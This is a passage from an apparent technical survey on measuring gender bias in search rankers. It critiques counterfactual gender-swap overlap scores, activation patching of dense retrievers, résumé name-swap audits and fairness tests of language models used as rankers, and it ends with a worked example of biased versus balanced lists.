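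The gaps in CRBO are small. On the sensitive queries, BERT scores 0.023 below BM25, a drop equal to its top two results trading places on 23 more queries in every hundred. On the non-gendered queries, the gap is 0.0026, equal to the same swap on fewer than three more queries in every hundred.

Abolghasemi and colleagues don't report a significance test for CRBO or how much it varies between queries. If its standard deviation across queries were 0.05, for example, and the two models' scores were independent, the gap on the sensitive queries would be nearly five standard errors, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. The gap on the non-gendered queries would be about one and a half standard errors, which chance could explain.

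The contrast between lists and models also depends on how one measures the lists. BM25's lists looked less biased than those of neural rankers by Rekabsaz and Schedl's signed averages, so with that measure the list test and the swap test might both have favoured BM25.

### Why BM25 does not score 1

If the query contains no gendered terms, replacing each "he" with "she" doesn't change any BM25 score, so the top ten should stay the same and CRBO should be exactly 1. The actual values are 0.9733 and 0.9761. Abolghasemi and colleagues call BM25 the least biased of the four models on this test but don't explain why its values are below 1, which must be due to the procedure.

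One likely cause is queries that contain a word from the swap list. A query about the weather in Charlotte doesn't mention gender, but if "Charlotte" is on the list, the swap renames the city in every passage. BM25 would then miss its original results and return passages about men whose name had become Charlotte. A few such queries would be enough to produce the whole shortfall. BM25 would have the same CRBO if the two rankings had nothing in common for six of the 215 sensitive queries, or for about 42 of the roughly 1,760 non-gendered ones, and matched perfectly for all the others.

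Ties are another possible cause. Two passages of equal length that contain the query's words equally often get the same BM25 score, and the software must put one of them first. Corsi and Urbano found ties in 72% of the rankings from systems that took part in a web-search evaluation between 2009 and 2014, and about a quarter of the documents were tied with another. If the software orders tied passages by when it indexed them, rebuilding the index after the swap can change their order. Ordering them by document ID would prevent this. Corsi and Urbano warn that doing so inflates the overlap between different search systems, but here it would remove a change unrelated to gender.

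A replacement that changed the number of words in a passage would also affect its BM25 score slightly, through the correction for length.

BM25's result can therefore serve as a rough baseline, because it indicates how far the procedure lowers CRBO for a ranker that ignores gender. The evidence that BERT responds to the swap is then its gap of 0.023 or 0.003 from BM25, not its full distance from 1. The baseline is rough because the same flaw in the procedure can affect the two models differently. For instance, exact ties are probably rarer among a neural model's scores, so they would lower BERT's CRBO less than BM25's.

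### Changes inherited from the first stage

BERT, MiniLM and TinyBERT only reorder BM25's top 1,000 passages. Abolghasemi and colleagues describe running the whole retrieval on the altered collection, so the re-rankers may have received different candidates after the swap.

How much this matters depends on why BM25's own results changed. If query words such as "Charlotte" caused the change, BM25 fetches largely different candidates after the swap, and even a gender-blind re-ranker would return a different top ten. If ties caused it, the candidates are almost the same 1,000 passages in a slightly different order. These re-rankers score each passage separately, so the order of the candidates does not affect the scores.

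These two cases give a rough range for how much of the change comes from BERT itself. On the sensitive queries, BERT's CRBO is 0.049 below 1. BERT itself accounts for 0.023 of that if it inherited all of BM25's shortfall, and for the full 0.049 if it inherited none. On the non-gendered queries, the range is 0.003 to 0.027, so BERT's own response to the swap could be close to zero there. This calculation assumes that the two effects are additive.

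Researchers could avoid the problem by fetching the 1,000 candidates once, swapping the gender only in those passages, and running the re-ranker again. Any change would then come from the re-ranker. Dense retrievers also avoid it, because they search the whole collection on their own. Abolghasemi and colleagues scored the lists of five dense retrievers but did not report CRBO for these models. They ran the models on ready-made indexes, and a swapped collection would have needed new ones.

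### What a high CRBO can hide

A model can favour one gender and still have a CRBO of 1. Suppose it adds 0.2 to the score of any passage with female wording, and its top four passages for "nurse" all have female wording, with scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. After the swap, all four have male wording and lose the bonus, so their scores fall to 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65. Their order stays the same, so the model's CRBO for this query is 1 if no other passage in the collection overtakes them.

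Swapping only some of the passages would expose the preference. If the swap changed only the first and third passages, their scores would fall to 0.80 and 0.70, while the others would stay at 0.95 and 0.85. The new order would be second, fourth, first, third, and the extrapolated overlap would drop to 0.83. Hall Maudslay and colleagues' original method, which swaps each document with probability one half, would therefore test for this kind of preference better than a full swap. Abolghasemi and colleagues acknowledge that they compare the original with only one altered collection and suggest more varied designs for future work.

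The full swap also doesn't compare gendered text with neutral text. A ranker that marked down male and female wording by the same amount would return the same lists after the swap, so its CRBO would be 1. It still wouldn't be gender-blind, because it would score the neutral version of a passage above the male and female versions. It would also tend to return more neutral lists, which score better on NFaiRR and TExFAIR.

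Neutral passages also affect the average, because the swap leaves them unchanged. They received roughly half of the exposure in the lists that Mousavian and colleagues had labelled for non-gendered queries. When all the leading candidates for a query are neutral, the top ten is unlikely to change much after the swap, even if the ranker is strongly biased.

When the lists do change, CRBO doesn't show which gender gained. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limitation with a related experiment on job searches, which swapped the gender of the query and left the collection unchanged. The experiment used Spanish, German, French and Portuguese, in which many job titles have a masculine and a feminine form, and compared the job titles that five language models ranked highest for each form.

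Among the Spanish queries, one model returned its least similar lists for "abogado" and "abogada", the masculine and feminine words for "lawyer". Eight of the top 20 results for the feminine form contained words such as "associate", "assistant" or "intern", compared with two for the masculine form. The overlap score shows only that the two lists differ, so the researchers had to read them to see that the feminine query returned more junior jobs.

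García-Sardiña and colleagues' overlap scores, which range from 0.89 to 0.95 in the main comparison, are on a different scale from CRBO values, though the numbers look similar. They take the plain average of the agreement at every depth, down to the end of lists with well over a thousand titles. They give 0.5 as the lowest possible score, but by their formula two random orderings of a long list would score roughly 0.5, and a complete reversal would score about 0.31.

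The same study shows that a model can be stable but inaccurate. The model with the highest overlap in three of the four languages was the least accurate of the five. A ranker that returned the same list for every query would have perfect overlap but be useless. In the CRBO comparison, BM25 is likewise stable but less accurate than BERT. It is stable because it ignores every word that is not in the query, gendered or not. Accuracy here is measured by mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the first relevant passage is nearer the top. On the non-gendered queries, BM25 scores 0.154 and BERT scores 0.342.

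### Whether sensitivity could make the lists fairer

Abolghasemi and colleagues conclude from the mismatch between CRBO and the list scores that a model's gender bias is distinct from the bias of the lists it returns. They cannot tell whether the bias that CRBO measures in the neural rankers contributes to those rankers' fairer lists.

A re-ranker's intrinsic bias could make its list fairer if it ran against the skew of the candidates. Suppose that BM25's candidates for a query are mostly male and that the re-ranker scores female wording slightly higher. It would move some female passages up and make the list more balanced. After the swap, the candidates would be mostly female, and the re-ranker would move up some passages that were originally male, so the order would change and CRBO would fall.

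The reversed order of the four models on the non-gendered queries fits this explanation, but also a simpler one. Neural rankers are more accurate than BM25, and that accuracy may bring more neutral passages to the top. They also process every word of a passage, so almost any edit can change their scores. If so, using a neural model would produce both the fairer lists and the lower CRBO, without either causing the other. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to know which gender each re-ranker prefers and by how much, which CRBO doesn't measure.

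## Scoring documents that differ only in gender, and tracing the difference inside the model

Researchers can find out which gender a ranker favours by using it to score several versions of one document against the same query. If the versions differ only in gendered wording, the gap between their scores gives the direction and size of the preference, neither of which CRBO measures.

### Score differences and preference rates

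Let s_m, s_f and s_n be the scores of the male, female and neutral versions of a document. Chen and colleagues compare each gendered version with the neutral one:

$$\Delta_{m-n}=s_m-s_n \qquad\qquad \Delta_{f-n}=s_f-s_n$$

A negative value means the neutral version scores higher. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives s_m − s_f, the score gap between the male and female versions.

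The preference rate is the share of documents for which one version outscores another. It ignores the size of the score gap, so it can disagree with the average gap. Suppose the male version leads by 0.01 on three documents and the female version leads by 0.50 on a fourth. The preference rate is 75% in favour of male wording, but the average gap is about 0.12 in favour of female wording.

The test also detects the two kinds of bias that a full gender swap can miss. A uniform bonus for one gender appears as a gap between the male and female versions, and an equal penalty on all gendered text appears as two negative differences.

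How far a document would move in a real list depends on how many other documents' scores fall inside the gap, which the test doesn't measure.

### Grep-BiasIR

The test needs matched versions of each document. In *Grep-BiasIR*, Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2023) wrote 118 queries that name no gender but touch on gender stereotypes. The queries cover seven topics: careers, domestic work, child care, cognitive abilities, physical abilities, appearance, and sex and relationships. Each query has one relevant and one non-relevant document, and each document has a male, a female and a neutral version, for 708 texts in total. The relevant documents and some of the non-relevant ones came from Google results, and the researchers wrote the rest.

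For the query "career opportunities nurse", the female version of the document is titled "Why Nursing is a Great Career Choice for Women", and its text recommends the career to "females". The male version uses "Men" and "males" instead. The neutral version's title ends in "You", and its text doesn't mention an audience.

The three versions differ slightly in meaning. An article about why nursing suits women is narrower than one about why it suits anyone. Someone who typed a query without a gender might reasonably want the broader article, so a lower score for gendered text is not clearly a fault. Comparing the male and female versions avoids this problem because both are equally narrow.

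Two postdoctoral researchers reviewed the texts, and the dataset includes only those they judged to be of high quality. They also labelled each query with the gender stereotypically associated with it, if both agreed. For instance, they labelled "How to easily clean at home" as "female". Krieg and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is small, and that the person who wrote the queries and both reviewers were women with a Western background.

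### How five dense retrievers score the versions

Chen and colleagues ran the dataset through five dense retrievers built on small language models: three versions of DistilBERT, one of BERT and one of MiniLM. They plotted the two differences for every document and found the same pattern in all five models. Many documents score about the same in every version. Where the scores differ, gendered versions tend to score below the neutral one, and female versions tend to score below male ones. According to the paper's abstract, models in earlier studies often scored male text above both female and neutral text, so the new results agree with those studies on male versus female text but not on male versus neutral text.

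The two differences are also correlated, at 0.83 to 0.89 depending on the model. Some correlation is inevitable because both subtract the same neutral score, but it would be only 0.5 if the three scores varied independently and equally. The higher value means that the male and female versions of a document usually gain or lose together relative to the neutral one. Assuming both differences are equally spread out, the gap between the male and female versions varies √(2(1 − ρ)) times as much as either version's gap from neutral, where ρ is the correlation, or 0.47 to 0.58 times as much. In these models, whether a text is gendered therefore affects its score about twice as much as which gender it mentions.

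The plots pool all seven topics, so they don't show whether the male lead shrinks or reverses on queries with a female stereotype. Chen and colleagues also don't report a significance test for the pattern. They present the pattern as the reason for their main experiment, which traces the differences through the network.

### Activation patching

All five models are transformers. A transformer gives each word a starting vector, called its input embedding, and then updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between word positions, and a block called the MLP then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model reduces the vectors to one for the whole document. Three models use the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, and the other two average the vectors over all positions.

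Activation patching finds the places in a network that carry a difference between two inputs. For each pair of versions, such as male and female, Chen and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the model on the lower-scoring version and stored all the internal values.
2. They did the same with the higher-scoring version.
3. They ran the lower-scoring version again, but replaced the value at one position in one layer with the stored value from the higher-scoring version. They then checked how far the score rose, and repeated this for each position and layer.

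If the score rises towards that of the higher-scoring version, the replaced value accounts for some of the difference between the two scores. The method requires both texts to have the same number of positions, so Chen and colleagues edited some documents. For example, they changed "9 triggers of hair loss" to "9 triggers of adult hair loss", and they padded other texts with a filler symbol. These edits can also affect the scores.

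They measured the effect of a patch as

$$\mathrm{PE}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt{1+(s_{\text{high}}-s_{\text{low}})^2}}$$

The denominator keeps documents with tiny gaps from dominating the average. Chen and colleagues say a value of 1 means that the patch accounts for the whole gap, but the formula only approaches 1 when the gap is large, so the values are not percentages of the gap. A patch that fully closes a gap of 3 scores 0.95, while one that fully closes a gap of 0.5 scores 0.45.

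Patching had an effect only at the gendered words and the start marker. At the gendered words, the effect was already present before the first layer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the gender signal originates in the input embeddings. But the design guarantees this effect, because when two texts differ in a single word, replacing that word's input embedding turns one text into the other and so produces the other text's score. The same would happen with texts that differ only in "red" and "blue", so the result doesn't show that the embeddings contain gender stereotypes.

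In the later layers of a DistilBERT model that uses the start marker as its summary, the effect at the gendered words fades while the effect at the marker grows, which suggests that attention moves the information from the words to the marker. In a DistilBERT model that averages all positions, the effect stays at the gendered words. These words go into the average directly, so the information doesn't have to move.

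### Path patching

A patched value can affect the score through any later part of the model. Path patching isolates one route, from a chosen sender to a chosen receiver. The researcher first stores the values for both versions of the text, then runs the lower-scoring version with the sender's value from the higher-scoring one and records the value that reaches the receiver. The researcher then runs the lower-scoring version again, replacing only the receiver's value with the recorded one, and measures the score.

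Chen and colleagues used attention heads as senders and the output of the last layer as the receiver. Of DistilBERT's 72 heads (twelve in each of six layers), two in the last layer had the strongest effects, and three in the layer before had weaker ones. The same heads mattered when comparing male with female, male with neutral, and female with neutral. In BERT, which has twelve layers, the main route also ran through two heads in the last layer, fed by one in the layer before.

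The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. DistilBERT is a smaller network derived from BERT, so four of the five models are closely related. In the fifth, MiniLM, the effects are smaller and spread over more heads. The researchers also selected heads that were at least two standard deviations from the average head. The effects they list for routes between heads are small, from 0.02 to 0.08.

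The analysis focuses on attention because attention had the largest effects in the first experiment. Chen and colleagues note that the MLP blocks may also play a role, but leave this to future work.

### Switching the heads off

Chen and colleagues tested whether these heads cause the score differences by replacing each head's output with its average over all documents, so that the output no longer depended on the text. The differences shrank in all three comparisons, and they shrank most between the male and female versions.

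But when Chen and colleagues compared gendered with neutral versions, switching off the heads did not shrink the largest gaps. In these cases, the neutral word also appeared in the query. For "when is a partner too tall?", the neutral version contains "partner", and the gendered versions replace it with a gendered word. The neutral version gains from the shared word, as it would even under BM25. When they excluded these documents, switching off the heads had a more even effect.

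Some of the baseline advantage of neutral text may also come from ordinary word matching. Krieg and colleagues made texts neutral with words such as "person", "people", "partner", "parent" and "you", and about 20 of the 118 queries in their published list contain one of these words. Chen and colleagues don't report how much of the advantage remains without these queries.

They suggest the failure occurred because the heads carry word matching as well as gender. The remaining gaps alone don't establish this. If all the benefit of the shared word passed through these heads, switching them off would have removed the gap, so at least part of that benefit must reach the document's vector by another route.

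Their other evidence is that the heads attend more to words from the query when the document is relevant than when it isn't, while their attention to gendered words is the same in both cases. However, the heads can't be comparing the document with the query, because a dense retriever processes the document without seeing the query. More likely, they pick out words that are central to the document's topic, which in a relevant document are often the words of the query. Either way, the heads do more than process gender, so removing them to reduce bias would risk making the search less accurate.

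### Steering the scores

Chen and colleagues also tried to change the scores without retraining the model. They took the average difference in internal values between, say, male and female versions of a document, multiplied it by a number α between −5 and 5, and added the result as the model ran. They tested this on 100 documents, intervening either at the input embeddings of the gendered words or at the last-layer heads.

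At the embeddings, the gap between male and female versions shrank towards zero whether α was positive or negative. If the added vector only made text more male or more female, positive and negative values should have had opposite effects. Chen and colleagues suggest that the vector may act as noise. This could happen if a large vector, added to both "he" and "she", masks the difference between them whichever way it points.

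The direction did matter at the heads. Setting α to 5 shifted the scores in favour of the female versions, and setting it to −5 shifted them in favour of the male ones. A developer could in principle use this to cancel a known preference, with far less compute than retraining.

The paper doesn't report how well the steered models still find relevant documents. Chen and colleagues warn that steering could disturb relevance, because the heads also respond to topic words. The vectors and the test documents came from the same small dataset, so it is uncertain whether the vectors would work on other text. The experiments also didn't cover rankers that compare several documents at once. Chen and colleagues don't settle what the right outcome of steering would be.

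### Résumés with the names swapped

The most common practical use of matched documents is auditing résumé searches. The job description is the query, the résumés are the documents, and the researcher changes the candidate's name.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models (models that turn a text into a vector) built on Mistral-7B. They put 80 first names on each of 554 résumés and compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each model and occupation, they took the top tenth of the results and tested whether male and female names appeared equally often. This test checks the ranked list, but it also measures the model's intrinsic bias. Every résumé appears under both male and female names, so the collection has no gender skew, and any imbalance in the results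 must come from how the model scores the names.

Male names had a significant advantage in 14 of the 27 tests (51.9%) and female names in three (11.1%). The other ten tests showed no significant difference. One model, GritLM, produced all three results favouring female names.

The comparisons within each racial group are hard to reconcile with this. Female names had the advantage more often than male names in both groups, by seven tests to five among names associated with White people and by 18 to four among names associated with Black people. But male names did better when the groups were combined. Wilson and Caliskan don't discuss the discrepancy, though part of it could arise because each comparison uses its own top tenth. The 51.9% figure is therefore weak evidence for a general preference for men.

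Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, measured how often changing the name on a résumé removes the candidate from the shortlist. They used four commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral to rank résumés for 154 job postings. A language model wrote 525 of the résumés, and the other 1,175 came from a public dataset. They defined exclusion as the share of the top n résumés that drop out of the top n after the name change. When the new name suggested the other gender, exclusion averaged 31.8% for the generated résumés and 25.5% for the public ones.

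They also ran the control that Abolghasemi and colleagues' experiment lacked, replacing names with others from the same gender and racial group. Résumés were excluded about as often as when the new name came from a different group. Removing the line breaks from a résumé also had a large effect. With Mistral's model, it pushed 73% of the top five generated résumés off the list.

These values are high partly because of selection. A résumé in the top five is there partly because its current wording happens to score well, so almost any edit is more likely to lower its score than to raise it. Exclusion can therefore be high even in a model with no gender preference.

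Comparing the two directions of the swap removes much of this effect. With Mistral's model and a shortlist of five, changing a male name to a female one excluded 63% of candidates, while the reverse change excluded 28%, which suggests a preference for male names. The other three models were more sensitive to changes from female to male, which suggests a preference for female names.

Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, estimated how much of the change in a profile's score is due to gender when its first name is changed. Kong used ColBERT, a retriever that compares the query and the document word by word, to score 55,440 pairs of short professional profiles that differed only in the first name. Scores differed 1.21 times as much when the two names had different genders as when they had the same gender. By this measure, about five sixths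 of the difference would have occurred without a change of gender.

In a smaller test, Kong replaced "Emily" with invented strings such as "Zephyrox". This changed scores by 13.7% on average, compared with 11.4% for swaps between real names of the same gender, such as "Emily" and "Lakisha". These figures measure only the size of the change, not which gender gained. They also depend on the set-up, because Kong ran ColBERT in a non-standard way. An earlier version of the code had left out one layer, and restoring it tripled the model's average sensitivity, from 0.037 to 0.115.

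Small changes in score can move candidates several places. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested an embedding model on synthetic résumés for five jobs, with 100 candidates for each. They gave the candidates nine different identities and found average score shifts of only 0.0013 to 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the average candidate moved four to five places, and between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates entered or left the top ten.

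These moves can't be attributed to gender because none of the nine identities changes gender alone. They also vary age, place of residence, languages or disability, and four keep the candidate male. Yashwant and colleagues also ranked candidates only against others with the same identity, so an equal penalty on every woman's score would go unnoticed, as it can in a full gender swap.

### Signals other than names

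A name swap also leaves other clues to gender in place. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) point out in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that a model can infer social identity from details such as a person's education and choice of words. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) measured how much gender information remains when names, pronouns and titles are removed. Using nine embedding models, they trained classifiers to predict gender from the structured details of a synthetic CV and a vector of its biography. The classifiers were right at least 96.9% of the time when the biographies included names, pronouns and titles, and 74.5% to 80.2% of the time when they didn't. Guessing would give 50%. A résumé with a new name may therefore carry mixed signals, and the swap may understate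 how differently the model treats real men and women.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of gender signal separately, though in salary estimates by language models rather than in search. In the main experiment, the male and female versions of 2,484 résumés differed both in name, title and pronouns and in descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic". All five models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. A follow-up varied the signals one at a time in four models, each tested in two recruiter roles. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

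Other audits of language models have found the opposite preference. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a 2026 audit of thirteen models' yes-or-no decisions on résumés, only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points. The largest gap, 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku, favoured women. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names, much as Chen and colleagues compared gendered text with neutral text. Adding either a male or a female name lowered one model's ratings of an underqualified candidate and raised another model's ratings of a well-qualified one. So the lower scores Chen and colleagues found for gendered text may be specific to the kind of model they tested.

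## Language models as rankers: balanced lists and unbalanced pairs

A large language model can produce gender-balanced lists and still tend to favour one gender when choosing between two documents. In *Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found this pattern using what they call the first fairness benchmark for language models used as rankers. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b, which are now several generations old.

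### Whole lists and pairs of articles

The data came from the 2022 Fair Ranking Track of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and cover 44 queries. For each query, Wang and colleagues selected 200 Wikipedia articles, some relevant to it and others drawn from articles relevant to other queries. Labels show whether an article is about a woman or a man.

In the list test, each model ranked all 200 articles. The score is the average exposure of the articles about women divided by that of the articles about men, so 1 means equal exposure. In the pair test, each model compared an article about a woman with one about a man and chose the more relevant. Either both were relevant to the query or neither was. Each model compared every pair in both orders, because language models often favour whichever text comes first. The score is the number of times the model chose the article about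 the woman divided by the number of times it chose the one about the man.

| Model | Lists | Relevant pairs | Irrelevant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.992 | 1.02 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.996 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| Llama2-13b | 1.030 | 1.87 | 3.16 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.988 | 0.42 | 0.87 |

The list ratios are all close to 1, while the pair ratios range from 0.42 to 3.16. Three of the models leaned more strongly towards women when neither article was relevant. In that case, the query gives little reason to choose either article, so other preferences can have more influence.

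The pair ratios make the preferences look larger than they were. For relevant pairs, GPT-4 put the woman's article first in 25% of cases and the man's in 23%. The other 52% are presumably pairs where its choice changed with the order of the articles. If those count as even splits, GPT-4 chose the woman's article in 51% of relevant comparisons and 55% of irrelevant ones. Llama2 chose it in 55% and 60%, and Mistral in 43% and 49%.

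The list test, by contrast, could hardly have found a strong preference. Wang and colleagues gave the language models only the articles' titles, and only two or three of each model's top 20 results were relevant. An almost random order would also have a ratio near 1.

The ranking procedure limited the ratio further. The models ranked five articles at a time, in a window that moved up the list one place per step. In a single pass from the bottom, no article can fall more than four places, so most of the list stays close to its starting order. If 100 articles about women and 100 about men alternated at the start, a model that always ranked articles about women above those about men would reach a ratio of only about 1.1. The pair test has no such limit, so the procedure may account for some of the contrast between the two tests.

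The contrast resembles the gap between output bias and intrinsic bias, but the pair test is weaker evidence of intrinsic bias than a gender swap, because the two articles are about different people and differ in more than gender. For a query about physics, the woman might be a leading physicist and the man a politician with a physics degree, so a ranker that ignored gender would still put her first. Such differences can't easily explain why Llama2 favoured women and Mistral favoured men on the same kind of pairs, but the two models may have responded differently to something else, such as how famous the people were.

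### Training on balanced pairs

Wang and colleagues then tried to correct Mistral's gender bias by fine-tuning it on about 140,000 pairs per dataset, with women's and men's articles as the right answer equally often. On held-out queries, the pair ratios moved closer to 1. The model's answers also became less consistent when they reversed the order of a pair. They consider this a good sign, because less predictable answers could reduce systematic bias.

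This reading is doubtful. A model that always chose the first article would change its answer whenever the order was swapped, so it would choose women and men equally often, but it would be useless as a ranker. Inconsistency is reasonable when two articles are equally relevant, but the model should consistently prefer a relevant article to an irrelevant one. Wang and colleagues report no accuracy results for the fine-tuned model, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning removed a gender preference or weakened the model's ability to judge relevance.

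### Pairs that control for content

An experiment can isolate gender even with two different documents if it swaps the names between them. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, did this with 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model read a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and chose the better candidate. It then chose again with the names swapped, so each gender had each CV once and each position once.

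The 22 models chose the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions, and each favoured women by a statistically significant margin. To produce this total, the models must have chosen the woman both before and after the names were swapped between CVs in at least 14% of the pairs. Most models also had a substantial tendency to pick the first CV, but this cancels out in the gender comparison.

When the same models rated CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10, women's advantage was negligible. A forced choice can reveal a preference too small to change a whole-number rating. But decisions on one CV at a time can still show a gap. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that ten of thirteen models answered yes for women significantly more often than for men, though for one the difference was only 0.18 percentage points.

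Showing a model two versions of the same document side by side works less well, because many models treat them as equal. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to divide $10,000 between two people requesting financial aid. When the requests were identical except for a male and a female name, the median model split the money equally every time. When the two people described different situations, it did so in 28% of cases. The models also had to rank the requests without ties, but some still gave both people the same rank, in 13.6% of the identical pairs and 2.4% of the pairs describing different situations.

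The average gap between the dollar amounts for men and women rose from $25 for identical requests to $102 for different ones, and Lukk concludes that tests with near-identical requests understate bias. But these averages ignore which gender received more, so random differences increase them instead of canceling out. Requests about different situations produce more random variation, which may explain part of the increase. When the models rated requests one at a time, Lukk found no gender effect. Scoring matched documents separately also avoids the equal splits, since the model never sees both versions together.

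A test of newer models found no significant difference between men and women in any of three formats. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications for jobs and loans and descriptions of emergency patients. The models rated each case, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked cases in groups of four, with ties allowed. In the rankings used to measure bias, the four cases differed in quality, and names rotated across them so that no demographic group had better cases overall. Being listed first raised a case's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of race or gender, though the data are consistent with the two effects being the same size.

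The models also tied every group of four otherwise identical cases, whether the names suggested different races or the cases differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties therefore do not necessarily reflect special caution about race or gender.

These results don't show that newer models have lost the preference Rozado found. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and used cases that differed in quality, which left less room for a small preference to decide the outcome. Their study could also miss small effects, since its least precise comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.22 standard deviations.

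### Re-rankers that reason before they score

Some newer re-rankers generate a chain of reasoning before they score or order documents. In *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) compared three re-rankers they class as reasoning models (Rank1, Qwen3-Reranker and ReasonRank) with three that they class as non-reasoning (MonoT5, RankZephyr and RankLLaMA). They used the same TREC collection as Wang and colleagues and measured output bias with attention-weighted rank fairness, or AWRF:

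$$\mathrm{AWRF}=1-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{exposure shares},\ \text{target shares})$$

The target combines each group's share of the relevant articles with its share of the world's population. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, d_JS, is 0 when the exposure matches the target, so a perfectly fair list scores 1.

Every re-ranker scored between 0.33 and 0.35, about the same as the lists it started from, even though the relevance of the results varied widely. Samuel and colleagues conclude that reasoning neither improves nor harms fairness. They point out that all six models learned only to judge relevance, and that the text often doesn't mention attributes such as geography.

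The overall score covers eight attributes, including geography, occupation and the age of the article, so it can hide a change in gender balance. Samuel and colleagues report gender separately for lists that began with mostly relevant results, but only as AWRF multiplied by nDCG, the measure of relevance. Dividing by each model's average nDCG gives a rough gender score of 0.98 for the starting lists and RankLLaMA, 0.97 for Qwen3-Reranker, 0.94 for Rank1, 0.93 for RankZephyr and ReasonRank, and 0.90 for MonoT5. Most of the re-rankers seem to have moved the lists slightly away from the gender target, with no clear divide between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

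Samuel and colleagues did not change the gender of any article, so their results can't show whether reasoning affects intrinsic bias.

### Changing the gender of the user

A ranker can also respond to the gender of the person searching. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models*, apply a counterfactual test to the user: if only the user's gender changes, the list should stay the same. Since a language model's output can vary between runs, they state the condition in terms of probabilities:

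$$P(L\mid \text{user is male})=P(L\mid \text{user is female})$$

Xu and colleagues asked several versions of ChatGPT and Llama 2 to rank news stories or jobs for a user with a given browsing or work history. The prompt either stated the user's gender (an explicit cue) or gave only a first name (an implicit one). Users with male names got more political news and service jobs, while those with female names got more medical jobs and more news about health, art, sports and everyday life. When the researchers removed the browsing history and asked for news based on the name alone, the differences between topics followed almost the same pattern (correlation 0.966).

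The change can be small. In one of their examples, a user called Jack got a story about a football player first, one about Taylor Swift second and one about golf third. For Sophie, the first two stories swapped places.

Xu and colleagues report that names caused two to four times as much gender and race unfairness as explicit labels. They measured unfairness by comparing how accurately the model predicts what users in each group will click on or apply for. This measure doesn't compare the lists themselves, so two very different lists would count as fair if they were equally accurate.

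The size of the effect is also uncertain. With two groups, the measure equals half the difference in accuracy, so the value of 0.220 for ChatGPT on jobs implies a difference of 0.44 between male and female names. But a separate comparison using the top three results instead of the top five gives almost identical accuracies of 0.500 and 0.502.

Explicit gender labels changed the lists considerably in the study by Wang and colleagues. Their standard prompt described the users as coordinators of Wikipedia projects. Adding "female" to that description raised GPT-4's exposure ratio from 0.996 to 1.258, and adding "male" lowered it to 0.950. Part of this shift may be a reasonable response to an ambiguous prompt, because a search system for "female WikiProject coordinators" could be understood as one that should return articles about women. The ratio for MonoT5, an older re-ranker, rose even more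 with "female", from 0.996 to 1.940, perhaps because the model treated the word as part of the query.

A list can also change a lot without shifting much in one direction. Keita and colleagues had five models recommend jobs for male and female versions of the same candidate. For GPT-4o-mini, the two top-five lists had an average Jaccard similarity (the number of shared jobs divided by the number of different jobs across both lists) of 0.372. Two lists with three jobs in common would score 0.43. Yet across the models, the lists for men leaned only slightly more towards management. Some of the difference between the lists is probably not due to gender, because a model can return different lists for the same request.

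## Why a balanced list can come from a biased model, and a skewed list from an unbiased one

The gender balance of a ranked list depends on which documents are available, how relevant they are, and how the ranker responds to gender. A biased ranker can therefore cancel an imbalance in the collection and return a balanced list, while an unbiased ranker will reproduce the imbalance.

### A worked example

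Suppose six documents match a query that has nothing to do with gender. Four have male wording (M1 to M4) and two have female wording (F1 and F2). They are equally long, and each contains one gendered term. Their true relevance to the query is as follows:

| Document | M1 | M2 | M3 | F1 | M4 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

A gender-blind ranker that judges relevance perfectly uses these numbers as its scores, so its top four are M1, M2, M3 and F1. Under TExFAIR's position weights, the three male documents get 0.832 of the gendered exposure and F1 gets 0.168. Each share is 0.332 away from one half, which makes TExFAIR 0.34.

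Swapping the gendered wording in all six documents changes none of this ranker's scores, so it returns the same four documents in the same order. Three of them now have female wording.

A second ranker estimates relevance just as accurately but adds 0.18 to the score of any document with female wording. F1 rises to 0.93 and F2 to 0.83, so the top four are F1, M1, M2 and F2. The female share of exposure is now 0.559, and TExFAIR is 0.88.

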